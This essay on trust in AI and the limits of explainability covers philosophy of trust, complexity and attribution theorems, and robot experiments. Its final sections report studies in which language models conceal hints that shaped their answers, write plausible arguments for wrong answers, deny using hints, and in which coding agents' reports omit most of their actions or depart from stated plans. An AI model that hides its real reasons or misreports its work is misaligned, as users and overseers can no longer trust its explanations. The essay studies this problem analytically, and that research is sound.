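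A reply by Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, points out that a reliable algorithm can become unreliable. In its example, a program correctly rates cancers as more serious when the patient lives near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the program may go on overrating the seriousness of those patients' cancers, and surgeons may remove tumours that would never have done any harm. The error would be hard to notice, since a patient who has had unnecessary surgery looks much like one whom surgery has cured. Aspirin is therefore an imperfect comparison, because it works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they take in new data.

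In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) answered critics by saying that their list of indicators is open to additions and that different indicators support different degrees of trust. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory less definite. The factory example suggests that any certificate for a learned system should at least state where and when the system was tested. The daughter would need to know whether the robot's good results came before or after its latest software update.

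### Which decisions need an explanation

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks the need for an explanation depends on the decision and what it does to people, so Shen and the defenders of reliability are wrong to ask whether a *system* needs to be explainable. A father can fairly demand to know why his young daughter hit her brother, but it does not matter if she suddenly starts dancing and cannot say why. Robbins considers it as odd to demand that AI be explicable in general as it would be to demand this of children.

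Plenty of useful software makes decisions that need no explanation. When a bank's program flags a payment as possible fraud, the bank locks the card until the customer confirms the payment. This may annoy the customer, but all anyone wants from the program is accuracy. Robbins also describes software that monitors emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of cardiac arrest. He says it cannot cause harm, because an operator who gets no alert is no worse off than one without the software. That seems too optimistic, since an operator who has come to rely on the alerts may take no alert as evidence that the caller's heart is fine.

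For decisions that do need an explanation, such as refusing a loan, Robbins argues that the explanation is useful only to someone who knows which reasons for refusal are acceptable. But a lender who knows this can have programmers write those reasons into an ordinary program, which makes machine learning unnecessary. He concludes that learned systems should not make such decisions. By this standard, a programmer should write the rule for when the care robot locks the front door, because locking it confines a person, but a learned system could listen for falls.

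The catch is weaker than it looks, because a lender may know that debt is an acceptable reason and race an unacceptable one without knowing how much weight to give debt, income and employment history. Machine learning could supply the weights, and an explanation could reveal whether race had affected the result. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, also focuses on decisions more than systems, but reaches a milder conclusion. Oversight and accountability suffer when nobody can explain a decision, so even people who care only about good outcomes have reason to want explanations. People can still use an opaque system if its role leaves them able to explain their own decisions. For example, a doctor who orders a scan because of an opaque warning, and treats the patient because of the scan, can explain the treatment.

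### Relying on machines and trusting people

The daughter cannot run any of the tests Shen recommends. Shen expects developers to prepare the certificates and present them to users, much as lawyers present evidence to a jury. But a jury hears from both sides, while the daughter would hear only from the side that wants to sell the robot. Shen recognises that trusting a machine differs from trusting the people who control it. For example, a country can be sure that a rival's nuclear weapons work and still not trust the rival with them. He calls such cases common and especially important but analyses them only briefly. Users are normally in this situation, because they get both the robot and the evidence about it from someone else.

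Many philosophers would say that only people can properly be trusted. They often start from Annette Baier's 1986 distinction between trust and mere reliance. Drivers are disappointed when a car does not start, but it would be strange for them to feel betrayed or demand an apology, as they reasonably might if a friend gave away a secret. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the debate, describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". Philosophers disagree about what this factor is, but candidates include goodwill towards the person who trusts and a commitment to do what she depends on. If machines are incapable of either, users can rely on them but not trust them.

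This dispute is partly about the word "trust". In Lee and See's sense, the daughter can trust the robot whether or not it has goodwill. *Caveat Usor* (2023) calls people who hope to develop trustworthy AI and then trust it "trust enthusiasts", and contrasts them with the many philosophers who reject such talk. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) finds that some prominent arguments against applying the word to machines are indecisive, and notes that restricting the word also makes it harder to say that people *distrust* a machine.

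The extra factor still matters in practice, because it covers situations nobody thought to write into the contract. A neighbour who had promised to keep the woman indoors at night would open the door in a fire without being told to, because he cares what happens to her. A robot will open it only if its designers thought of fires or its training happened to prepare it for them.

Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, bases the demand for explanation on this richer idea of trust. Customers who know that a barista fills orders quickly and correctly are only relying on the barista. To trust someone, a person also needs good reason to believe that the other will act on her behalf. Suppose a broker earns a client a decent return by investing in coal, knowing that the client is committed to fighting climate change. The client can still feel betrayed, because how and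 why the broker acted also matter. A client who knows nothing about the broker's methods or reasons therefore cannot judge whether to trust him.

Learned systems fail this test. Deep Patient, a network trained on the records of 700,000 people, predicted diabetes, schizophrenia and some cancers better than simpler programs did, but nobody could explain how it reached its predictions. In von Eschenbach's view, doctors could call it reliable, but that alone would not justify trusting it.

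Von Eschenbach's position sounds like Winikoff's, except that he does not require the patient to get an explanation. Patients trust a doctor without studying the biology behind a prescription, and can trust the results of an AI system in a similar way. The patient trusts the doctor to be competent and to act in the patient's interest. The doctor trusts the judgement of a technician, who can presumably understand some account of why the system produced its result. The patient is really trusting this whole arrangement of people, institutions and machines, which von Eschenbach calls a socio-technical system. Companies and hospitals can make it more trustworthy through better norms and audits, even if the software stays opaque to most of the people involved. Von Eschenbach also uses this argument to answer Robbins, saying that AI can contribute to high-stakes decisions because it is not the only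 decision-maker.

The argument is weakest in its reliance on the technician, because von Eschenbach writes elsewhere in the same paper that deep learning may never be transparent to anyone, including experts. If the technician cannot understand the system either, she has to rely on how it performed in tests. The patient is then trusting people to have tested it properly, and that trust depends on the kind of evidence Shen recommends. The two alternatives to explanation therefore depend on each other, since users need someone they can trust to run the tests, and that person needs test results to judge the system.

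Institutions can also give people reason to trust someone who does not deserve it. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without medical qualifications. Her patients very likely believed she was competent, since they had no way of knowing she had never qualified. A certificate on a care robot would put the daughter in much the same position, unless she could find out who issued it and what they checked.

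### The comparison with human explanations

People trust one another even though they often give false accounts of their own motives. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality, and why. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Their explanations were plausible and sincere, but did not describe what had actually influenced their choice.

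Critics of the demand for explainable AI complain of a double standard. Durán and Jongsma note that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners whose workings they cannot fully explain, and that society generally accepts explanations people give after the event. Von Eschenbach replies that people do not want a description of the mechanism from each other. A patient deciding whether to trust a surgeon wants to know her reasons and whether they take his interests into account. A complete account of her brain would not help him trust her. This is a fair description of what people ask for, but the difficulty remains because the stated reasons may not be the real ones.

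A better reply is that trust in people has other supports. A patient can question a doctor and ask a colleague whether her answers make sense. This can reveal that she has no good reason for the treatment, although it will not uncover motives she is unaware of. The doctor also has an incentive to be careful, because she knows she may be blamed or lose her licence. A robot has no such incentive, although its manufacturer does. Finally, patients have a lifetime's experience of other people. A doctor who can recognise a broken arm in the morning will recognise one in the afternoon, and a person who knows what chocolate sauce looks like can identify it without a spoon in view. A learned system's record on familiar cases is a poorer guide to unfamiliar ones, because it may have succeeded by means that would not occur to a human observer.

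Machines can be tested in a way that people cannot because, as Shen points out, the same input always gives the same output. Suppose an applicant suspects that a loan officer turned her down because of her ethnicity. The officer may sincerely deny it, and nobody can wipe his memory and show him the same application under a different name. With a program, an auditor can run the application under both names and compare the results. This test requires level 2 access, so the applicant would still depend on the auditor.

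If trust always required a faithful explanation, people could hardly trust anyone, so the lack of one is not enough reason to distrust a learned system. But a machine may still deserve less trust than a person with an equally good record, because users often cannot question it, blame it or guess how it will fail.

### Kinds of trust that need explanation

Philosophers who think people can trust AI mean different things by trust, and Durán and Pozzi describe several accounts. One defines trusting a system as relying on it without monitoring it. Another defines it as giving the system discretion over some matter while holding its designers to certain expectations. A third reduces trust in AI to trust in its designers and developers, and a fourth credits AI systems with a minimal kind of agency. Whether the daughter needs an explanation may depend on which of these she has in mind. To leave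 the robot unmonitored while she works, she needs to expect it to behave well, and a good record might be enough for that. But to treat it as something that acts on her mother's behalf, she would have to know something about its reasons.

The Melbourne philosopher Sam Baron argues in *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025) that the kinds of trust appropriate for AI do not require explainability. He accepts that explainability is plausibly necessary for some kinds of trust, but argues that those kinds are not appropriate for AI. He presented the same argument in an August 2025 University of Sydney talk, also titled *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025).

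If Baron is right, von Eschenbach's analysis of the broker could be entirely correct and still give no reason to demand explanations from a robot, because it would describe a relationship that nobody should try to have with a machine. This argument risks making the question too easy. Users who talk to a friendly robot every day may well come to expect goodwill from it, whether or not philosophers think they should, and telling them that this is the wrong kind of trust will not protect them.

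Another philosopher, Ning Fan, has replied that opacity disqualifies AI systems as proper objects of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends Baron's claim, which he summarises as the view that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis, meaning past cases that support a conclusion about future ones. The strength of that basis depends largely on how closely the past cases resemble the future ones. Ten thousand quiet evenings give the daughter good reason to expect that the robot will handle another quiet evening, but very little evidence of what it will do if the kitchen catches fire.

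## When no accurate explanation is simple enough to understand

Since the care robot's record is a poor guide to fires, the daughter might ask for an explanation that covers them, but there may not be one she can use. Every accurate account may be too long for anyone to take in. A short account may exist but rely on concepts she lacks, just as a physicist's reasons for believing in the Higgs boson take years of study to follow. Or the robot's skill may be tacit, like riding a bicycle, which people can do without being able to explain how. These obstacles need different remedies. For example, teaching could help if the daughter lacks a concept, but not if the shortest accurate account is still too long.

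### Why an exact explanation cannot be shorter than the system

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats the problem of length mathematically. Like Shen, it defines an AI system as a function f that turns inputs into outputs. An explanation is a second function, g, that imitates f and is simple enough for people to understand. The paper measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes the function. A million alternating heads and tails have a low K because a one-line program can print them, while a million random coin tosses almost certainly have a high K because no program much shorter than the list can reproduce it. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount.

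Suppose a user can understand explanations of up to k bits. The explanation error of f at that limit is the smallest error of any explanation of k bits or fewer. Rao measures it either as an average over the inputs the system receives or at the worst input. Raising the limit never increases the error, which reaches zero once k equals K(f).

The complexity gap theorem states that any explanation g significantly simpler than the system f must give a different output from f for at least one input. If g matched f on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) would then be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

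A small example shows how rarely short explanations exist. Suppose the robot has ten on/off sensors (dark or light, coat on or off, smoke or no smoke, and so on) and decides only whether to lock the door. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of sensor readings. A policy gives a yes or no for each combination, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies, a 309-digit number.

If explanations can be at most 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of ordinary computer text, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰⁰ possible programs, which is fewer than 2¹⁰¹. Each computes at most one policy, so fewer than one policy in 2⁹²³ has an exact explanation that short. With a limit of 800 bits, fewer than one in 2²²³ does.

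Short explanations cover very few policies even if they are allowed to be wrong on a tenth of the inputs. Each explanation then covers every policy that differs from it on at most 102 of the 1,024 combinations, which is fewer than 2⁴⁸¹ policies. Together, all the explanations of up to 100 bits cover fewer than 2¹⁰¹ × 2⁴⁸¹ = 2⁵⁸² policies, or less than one in 2⁴⁴². To cover every policy, some explanations would have to be at least about 540 bits long, more than half the length of the complete table of answers.

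Rao's proof also supports the claim that, for a random policy, every explanation up to roughly 18% of the length of the complete table is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This includes the 100-bit explanations here. Rao extends the claim to every explanation even slightly shorter than the table, which is too strong. An explanation that copies three quarters of a large table and gives the more common answer for the rest is wrong on at most an eighth of the inputs.

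### What the theorem leaves open

The count covers every possible policy, and almost all of them lock the door for some combinations of sensor readings and open it for others without any pattern. Nobody would build or train such a robot. The sunset rule has a table with 1,024 rows like any other policy, but one sentence describes it exactly because eight of the ten sensors make no difference. Learned systems also have to find patterns, since a system that only memorised its examples would fail on new ones.

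One way to explain a system whose output changes smoothly with its continuous readings is to divide the range of each reading into steps and list the output for every cell of the resulting grid. With ten steps per reading, three readings give 1,000 cells and ten readings give ten billion. But readings usually vary together, which can make the explanation shorter. In Rao's example, data with 1,000 dimensions lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, so the length of the explanation depends on the 10 dimensions rather than the 1,000.

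A network's size is also a poor guide to how complicated its behaviour is. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, describes explanations as lossy compression. People can absorb only so much information, so as models grow, explanations must leave out more. But Sarkar also mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained separately. No general method exists for computing K, so an engineer cannot use the theorem to show that a particular robot is beyond explanation.

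Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that an explanation gives at least one wrong answer. An explanation of the ten-sensor robot could be right about 1,023 combinations and wrong about one that never occurs, an average error of less than 0.1%. That low average would not be very reassuring, though, if the one wrong answer were about smoke in the hall.

Most importantly, Rao's main result concerns explanations of everything a system does, while users usually ask about one decision. For any evening, the robot could report what it did and what it would have done if any single sensor had read differently. This report would take eleven yes-or-no answers, however complicated the policy. Human explanations are also local. In one of Sarkar's examples, an employee explains being late by saying that the bus was cancelled, and nobody expects an account of how the employee's mind works.

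Rao proves that a local explanation never needs a larger error than a global one of the same length. Rao also claims that local explanations stay very short even as the neighbourhood grows, but this is less secure. The proof works when the neighbourhood is so small that the output barely changes. For larger neighbourhoods, it divides the neighbourhood into pieces but doesn't count the length needed to list an answer for each piece. The eleven answers are similarly limited because they leave out the other 1,013 combinations, and a fire would probably change several sensors at once.

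Even when a system's policy is simple, there may be no manageable answer to why the system learned that policy instead of another. The answer lies partly in the training data. Sarkar calculates that fifty people working eight hours a day would need nearly 300 days to check the labels on ImageNet's 14 million pictures at 30 seconds each. A thousand people would need almost four years to read the text used to train the language model GPT-3. Developers may also withhold or destroy the data. Sarkar compares explaining a model without its data to explaining a river's course by the motion of the water while ignoring the valley.

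### Whether regulation demands the impossible

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can understand, and negligible explanation error. Regulators would have to limit system complexity, accept some error, or give up on explanations that humans can understand. Rao suggests that the EU's AI Act and American guidance for banks and medical devices may set goals that cannot all be met.

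A rule that set both a maximum length and a maximum error for every explanation could be impossible to satisfy for some systems. A rule that required "full explainability" in a few sentences would be worse, because an explanation with zero error must be at least as long as K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes the system's function f.

But the proof of the general claim doesn't show that the error has to be large. It relies on a lower bound equal to the smallest possible change in a single output, and this bound does not grow as systems become more complex. For systems too complex for people to follow, the three aims conflict if a regulator counts any wrong answer as a failure, but they may not conflict if the regulator cares about average error.

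Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This does not require a simplified copy of the whole system. In the Austrian credit case, the EU's court suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company can do that even for an extremely complicated program by running it again with different data.

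Rao's practical advice is better than the impossibility claim. For each purpose, regulators should state how complex an explanation may be and how much error they will accept, then check that both limits are achievable. However, nobody can compute the shortest adequate explanation of a given system. A company can show that a requirement is achievable by producing an explanation that meets it, but failing to produce one is weak evidence that none exists.

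### Scoring inputs by their influence

Many programs that explain learned systems use feature attribution, which scores how much each input (or "feature") influenced one decision. The daughter's phone might show that darkness contributed 70% to locking the door and the empty hall 30%. Two common methods are SHAP, which averages the effect of adding an input to different combinations of the others, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the effects of small changes in an input along a path from a reference case to the actual one.

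*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) examines whether such scores show what would happen if an input changed. It studies methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a system adds up separate contributions from its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's own contribution.

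An explanation can satisfy completeness without showing how a change in an input would affect the result. Suppose a loan program looks only at income. It gives one applicant 60 points and the average applicant 50, so completeness requires income to score +10. Two versions of the program could both give these results, yet one might award more than 60 points for a slightly higher income and the other fewer than 60. Income scores +10 in both versions, so the applicant cannot tell from the score whether a pay rise would help.

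The theorem extends this to systems with many inputs, under two assumptions. The baseline must include some cases outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and the class of possible systems must include functions made of straight pieces joined together, as the class of ordinary neural networks does. Then, for any behaviour near the applicant and any score, there is a possible system with both. One can construct it by keeping the function the same near the applicant and changing it further away until the average gives the desired score.

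It follows that no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing. Suppose a user wants to distinguish systems in which more income helps from those in which it hurts. Let sensitivity be the chance of recognising a system of one kind and specificity the chance of recognising one of the other, each taken for the least favourable system. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

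which is no better than a coin toss. A score of zero is equally unreliable as a sign that an input makes no difference. Researchers in one study had drawn that conclusion about eligibility criteria for clinical trials whose scores were close to zero.

Like the complexity gap theorem, this is a result about the worst case, so real systems might behave better. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tables and three image collections. For 20 cases per network, they changed one input at a time, ran the network again and compared the output with the result expected from the scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods based on how the output responds to small changes to the inputs did much better on some of the tables, but no method did much better than guessing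 on images. These results suggest that the theorem matters in practice.

The suggested remedy is to define the question exactly and run the system many times. For a system whose output cannot change too abruptly, roughly 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% reliability and no false alarms, whether small changes to ten pixels affect the output. This supports Shen's emphasis on testing, since running a system may be a easier way to answer even a question about why it acted than scoring its inputs. However, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

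### Attempts to rescue attribution

Later researchers have looked for ways around the theorem. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness too restrictive and keeps only linearity, so the theorem doesn't apply to its method. That alone doesn't show that the scores are informative. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that ordinary attribution fails even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated inputs, but also proves a positive result for scoring whole groups. From a group score, an applicant could learn that her finances as a whole counted against her, but not whether the cause was her income or her debt.

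Correlation causes another problem when a company retrains its system. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it ranks every input. In their example, a lender trains the same kind of model on the same data 20 times, changing only the random starting point. SHAP can rank income as the main reason for a decision in about half the models and debt-to-income ratio in the other half. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed instability of this kind.

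The scores can still be correct for the model that made the decision, but an applicant who receives "income" as the main reason may learn more about the lender's random starting point than about lending. Averaging the scores over at least 25 models makes such reversals rare, but the method then has to report ties between inputs it cannot rank. Caraker and colleagues argue that providers of high-risk systems should disclose the instability under Article 13, which requires them to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks. On this reading, Article 13, which Rao suspects is impossible to satisfy, requires companies to disclose the limits of their explanations.

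The most general result concerns what a user can conclude from a local explanation, which explains a single decision. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider a user who starts with every system she cannot yet rule out. She uses the decision to rule out the systems that would have decided differently, then uses the explanation to rule out those that would have received a different one. They call the explanation informative if, on some sample of other cases, the remaining systems can produce fewer patterns of decisions than the systems left after the decision alone. Otherwise, she learns nothing more about the system's behaviour from the explanation than she had already learned from the decision.

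Four common kinds of explanation fail this test if the system may be arbitrarily complicated. Each becomes informative if the user also knows something that limits the system's behaviour.

| Kind of explanation | Example for a refused loan | Extra knowledge that makes it informative |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the effect of a tiny change) | Income is adding two points per €1,000 | The effect itself changes only gradually |
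| SHAP scores | Income counted for −10 points | The system is a decision tree with a limited number of steps |
| Anchor (a rule for similar cases) | 95% of applicants under 25 with low incomes are refused | The tree has limited steps, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual (a case with a different result) | An income of €32,000 would have been enough | The tree has limited steps, or no smaller change would have been enough |

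The counterfactual is less informative on its own than it looks, because in a sufficiently complicated system an applicant with €32,000 could get the loan while one with €32,001 did not. If €32,000 were guaranteed to be the nearest successful case, the applicant would know that no smaller change would work, but programs that search for counterfactuals rarely guarantee this. The robot's eleven answers avoid this problem only because its sensors are either on or off. If it measured light on a continuous scale, an answer about one exact level would strictly apply only to that level.

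Günther and colleagues also prove that any finite number of explanations remains uninformative in the same circumstances, though for anchors the proof requires that their rules do not overlap. They count explanations as informative only if the user can rule something out with certainty, and they leave open what she could conclude with high probability. The proofs cover only tabular data. Still, people do use explanations to predict other cases, and the results show that to justify this they need reason to believe that the system is simple or changes smoothly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise says that every attribution method relies on assumptions, which should be stated alongside its scores.

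These results give some support to Langley's preference for systems that are open to inspection from the start. Local explanations are most dependable for systems that are already simple, and these systems may not need a separate program to explain them.

### Concepts the user lacks

In 2016 the program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes the move as a well-known example of knowledge that only a machine has. It would have been accurate to tell Lee that the move improved AlphaGo's chances of winning, but he would not have learned why it did. A better explanation would have needed ideas that Go players did not yet have.

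Schut and colleagues tried to teach people such ideas from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself without studying human games. They searched its network's activity for patterns that corresponded to choosing one plan over another, and treated each as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if it contained something missing from human games and another AI program could learn it and use it to choose moves.

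They then turned the concepts into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece on the side of the board where the fighting is. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row to prepare to regroup on the other side. After studying AlphaZero's choices, the grandmasters found its moves more often than before.

Four people are a small group, but the result suggests that missing concepts need not be a permanent barrier. However, the researchers avoided the need for new words by relying on the grandmasters' ability to generalise from examples. A beginner given the same puzzles would probably see no reason for a queen to move backwards. Most users are beginners with the machines they rely on, and they may not have the time it takes to find shared concepts.

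The grandmasters did learn to predict some of AlphaZero's moves. A spectator who only wants to know whether AlphaZero will win does not need to predict its moves, because the program's record is enough. The care robot is a harder case because there is no final score to judge who was right. If the robot locks the door for a good reason that has no name in any human language, the daughter cannot tell this from a fault.

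### Knowledge that resists words

People also have skills they cannot explain to each other. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and one of his examples was recognising a face. Someone can pick out a friend in a crowd but cannot describe the face well enough for a stranger to do the same. Similarly, a nurse can feel where a vein is, and an experienced baker can feel when dough is ready, but a novice who hears "it should be springy" still has to touch the dough. More broadly, Sarkar argues that people cannot fully examine their own minds, because they do many things unconsciously and have no access to the activity of their own neurons.

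A care robot that helps a woman out of her chair might learn from pressure sensors in its hands how firmly to hold her arm and when to let go. If she asks why it let go, the full answer might be that several hundred readings changed in a particular way over half a second. "You seemed steady" is easier to understand, but it also describes some patterns of pressure in which the robot would have kept hold.

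The comparison with human skill is imperfect, because engineers can record every number inside the robot and replay the moment when it let go, while the nurse cannot inspect her own neurons. Sarkar doubts that this access helps much, since someone still has to summarise the raw numbers at a useful level. Physicists can describe how water flows without mentioning its molecules, but nobody has a comparable description of most networks. When a machine's knowledge seems tacit, then, either no short summary exists or people lack a concept for the pattern.

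Access does help with testing, since an engineer can change the pressure readings one at a time and see when the robot would have held on. Users can also learn by experience, as the grandmasters learned from examples. If the woman stands up twenty times with the robot's help and a carer beside her, she may learn more about its grip than any description could tell her, but she will still have little idea what it would do if she fainted.

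## When the explanation does not match what the machine did

"You seemed steady" is a good answer to the woman's question if her steadiness made the robot let go of her arm. But the robot might have said the same thing every time it let go, including the time she fell, so she cannot tell from the sentence alone whether that was the reason. Researchers therefore compare machines' explanations with other evidence of what the machines did, and they often find that the two do not match.

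### A robot that opens medicine bottles

Even a display of a machine's real workings can give people a one-sided view of it. For *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) built a robot that opens medicine bottles and measured separately which components made it succeed and which made people trust it.

The robot learned from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with force sensors. Its symbolic planner learned which sequences of actions (such as grasping, pushing, twisting and pulling) open a bottle. Its haptic model, a neural network, learned to use the forces on the gripper to choose the next action. The complete robot combined the two.

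The combination opened bottles significantly more often than either component did alone. Neither component clearly outperformed the other overall (p = 0.72). The planner did slightly better on a bottle without a lock and coped better with unfamiliar bottles. The haptic model did better on the hardest lock, which opens only if the robot pinches the cap at particular points.

For the trust experiment, 150 people watched videos of the robot succeeding once and failing once. Four of the five groups also saw an explanation. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they trusted the robot to open a bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt without any explanation and repeatedly guessed the robot's next action from a list of eight. Edmonds and colleagues report these averages:

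| Explanation | Trust rating | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Live display of planned steps and gripper forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Live display of planned steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Live display of gripper forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Written summary after the video | 70.1 | 59.3% |

Showing people the robot's planned steps raised their trust by about ten points, while showing them the gripper forces made no significant difference. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the components that increase trust the most need not be the ones that contribute most to performance. They suspect that the planned steps made the robot look like a rational decision-maker and that the force display was tedious to watch. However, the six-point gap between the two groups was not itself significant, which weakens the contrast.

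The experiment also does not show whether the extra trust was justified. Every group watched the same robot, so ratings of 72 and 82 cannot both be the right level of trust. The display of planned steps was faithful, but people who saw only that display learned nothing about the forces that matter most on the hardest lock. The written summary helped people predict the robot's behavior without making them trust it more, which might be the better result if their trust was already high enough.

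### Changing a cause and reading the explanation

Edmonds and colleagues could display the robot's planning because they had built the planner. Winikoff's coffee agent similarly draws its explanations from the goals and plans that determine its actions. When a language model explains its own output, the explanation is not guaranteed to reflect the process that produced that output, so researchers have to test whether it is faithful.

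The main test is to change something that affects the behaviour and see whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose an engineer suspects that the care robot takes account of the daughter's car. She runs the same evening twice, changing only whether the car is in the drive. If the robot locks the door only when the car is missing, the car affects the decision. If the robot then explains the lock by saying only that it is dark, it has left out a cause.

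This test can expose a missing cause, but it cannot show that an explanation is complete. An explanation that mentions the car may still leave out other influences the engineer never thought to vary. The test also requires the ability to run the system at will, which Shen calls level 2 access and which the daughter does not have.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested language models' reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before its answer and that people often read as its explanation. They gave the models questions with added material that suggested a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), this material shifted the models' answers significantly, but the traces did not mention it.

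### How often models disclose a hint

The AI company Anthropic repeated the test in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), using two models trained to write long traces, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Some hints were innocuous, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. Others were more troubling, such as a message that gave the model the answer and told it that it had gained unauthorised access to a system. The researchers first established that a model had used a hint, then checked whether its trace mentioned the hint.

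On average across all kinds of hint, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the troubling kind, which included the unauthorised-access message, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The unfaithful traces were on average substantially longer than the faithful ones, so the models did not leave out the hints to be brief. A user who takes a long, careful-looking trace as a sign of honesty could therefore be mistaken.

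Anthropic then trained Claude on hard mathematics and programming problems, hoping that a model that relied more on its trace would also disclose more in it. Disclosure rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote an argument for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's illustration, a model gets a hint that fish increases cancer risk and writes a long case against fish without mentioning the hint.

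Those traces were plausible enough that a reader could follow every step and end up believing something false. Asking the model directly may not help either. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes reasoning models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using the hint. This is a problem for Papagni and colleagues, who hoped that users could guard against false explanations by questioning the machine.

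### Why the disclosure rates vary

The percentages depend heavily on who or what judges whether a trace mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026), which tested several families of models, used two automatic classifiers for this. One classified 69.7% of the traces as faithful and the other 82.6%. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, the classifiers differed by 43 percentage points. Their rankings of the models were stable, however, so such tests are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a user should believe one.

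Both figures are much higher than Anthropic's, but the models, hints and classifiers were different, so the comparison is poor evidence that models have become more candid. In every model family *Lie to Me* tested, models disclosed hints that involved social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. Users are also more likely to reveal what they would like to hear than to send a model a stolen answer key. If the daughter asks, "You were right to lock the door, weren't you?", a language model might agree because of how she phrased the question and then cite the dark as its reason.

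Many users read only a model's answer, and a model can acknowledge a hint in its reasoning trace but leave it out of the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares traces with the answers that follow them. The gap between the two varies greatly from model to model. Evidence that a model's traces are fairly faithful therefore does not show that its users get faithful explanations.

Another test removes the trace and checks whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model did not need the written reasoning and may have produced it to fit an answer it would have given anyway. Tamera Lanham and colleagues used this test in 2023 and found that faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and then fell. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions that interpretation. A very capable model may answer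 an easy question correctly with or without a trace, just as an adult can multiply 7 × 8 with or without writing it down. The test may therefore be measuring how good the model is at the task.

### Agents that report on their own work

These experiments used quiz questions, whereas people increasingly delegate whole tasks to software agents and read a report afterwards. The report mainly describes what the agent did and only partly explains why. But an explanation of why an agent ran the tests cannot be faithful if the agent never ran them.

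*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for 83% of the sessions. Each session leaves three records: the agent's stated plan, its final report, and a log of its actions (typically about 59), such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the surrounding software writes the log, so the log can be used to check both.

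The reports left out most of the actions in the log, mentioning 9.4% of them on average. A second language model that saw only the report and tried to reconstruct the kinds of action taken scored 0.20 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missing and invented actions. Some omission is unavoidable, since a report covering every action would be as long as the log. More worryingly, reports on sessions that later needed human correction were only 1.6 percentage points less complete than the others, so a developer could not identify those sessions by how much the report covered.

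To compare plans with actions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted all the steps into six types and looked for the longest sequence of steps that appears in the same order in both records. Write P for the plan, L for the log and LCS for the length of that sequence. Then

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / (number of steps in P)

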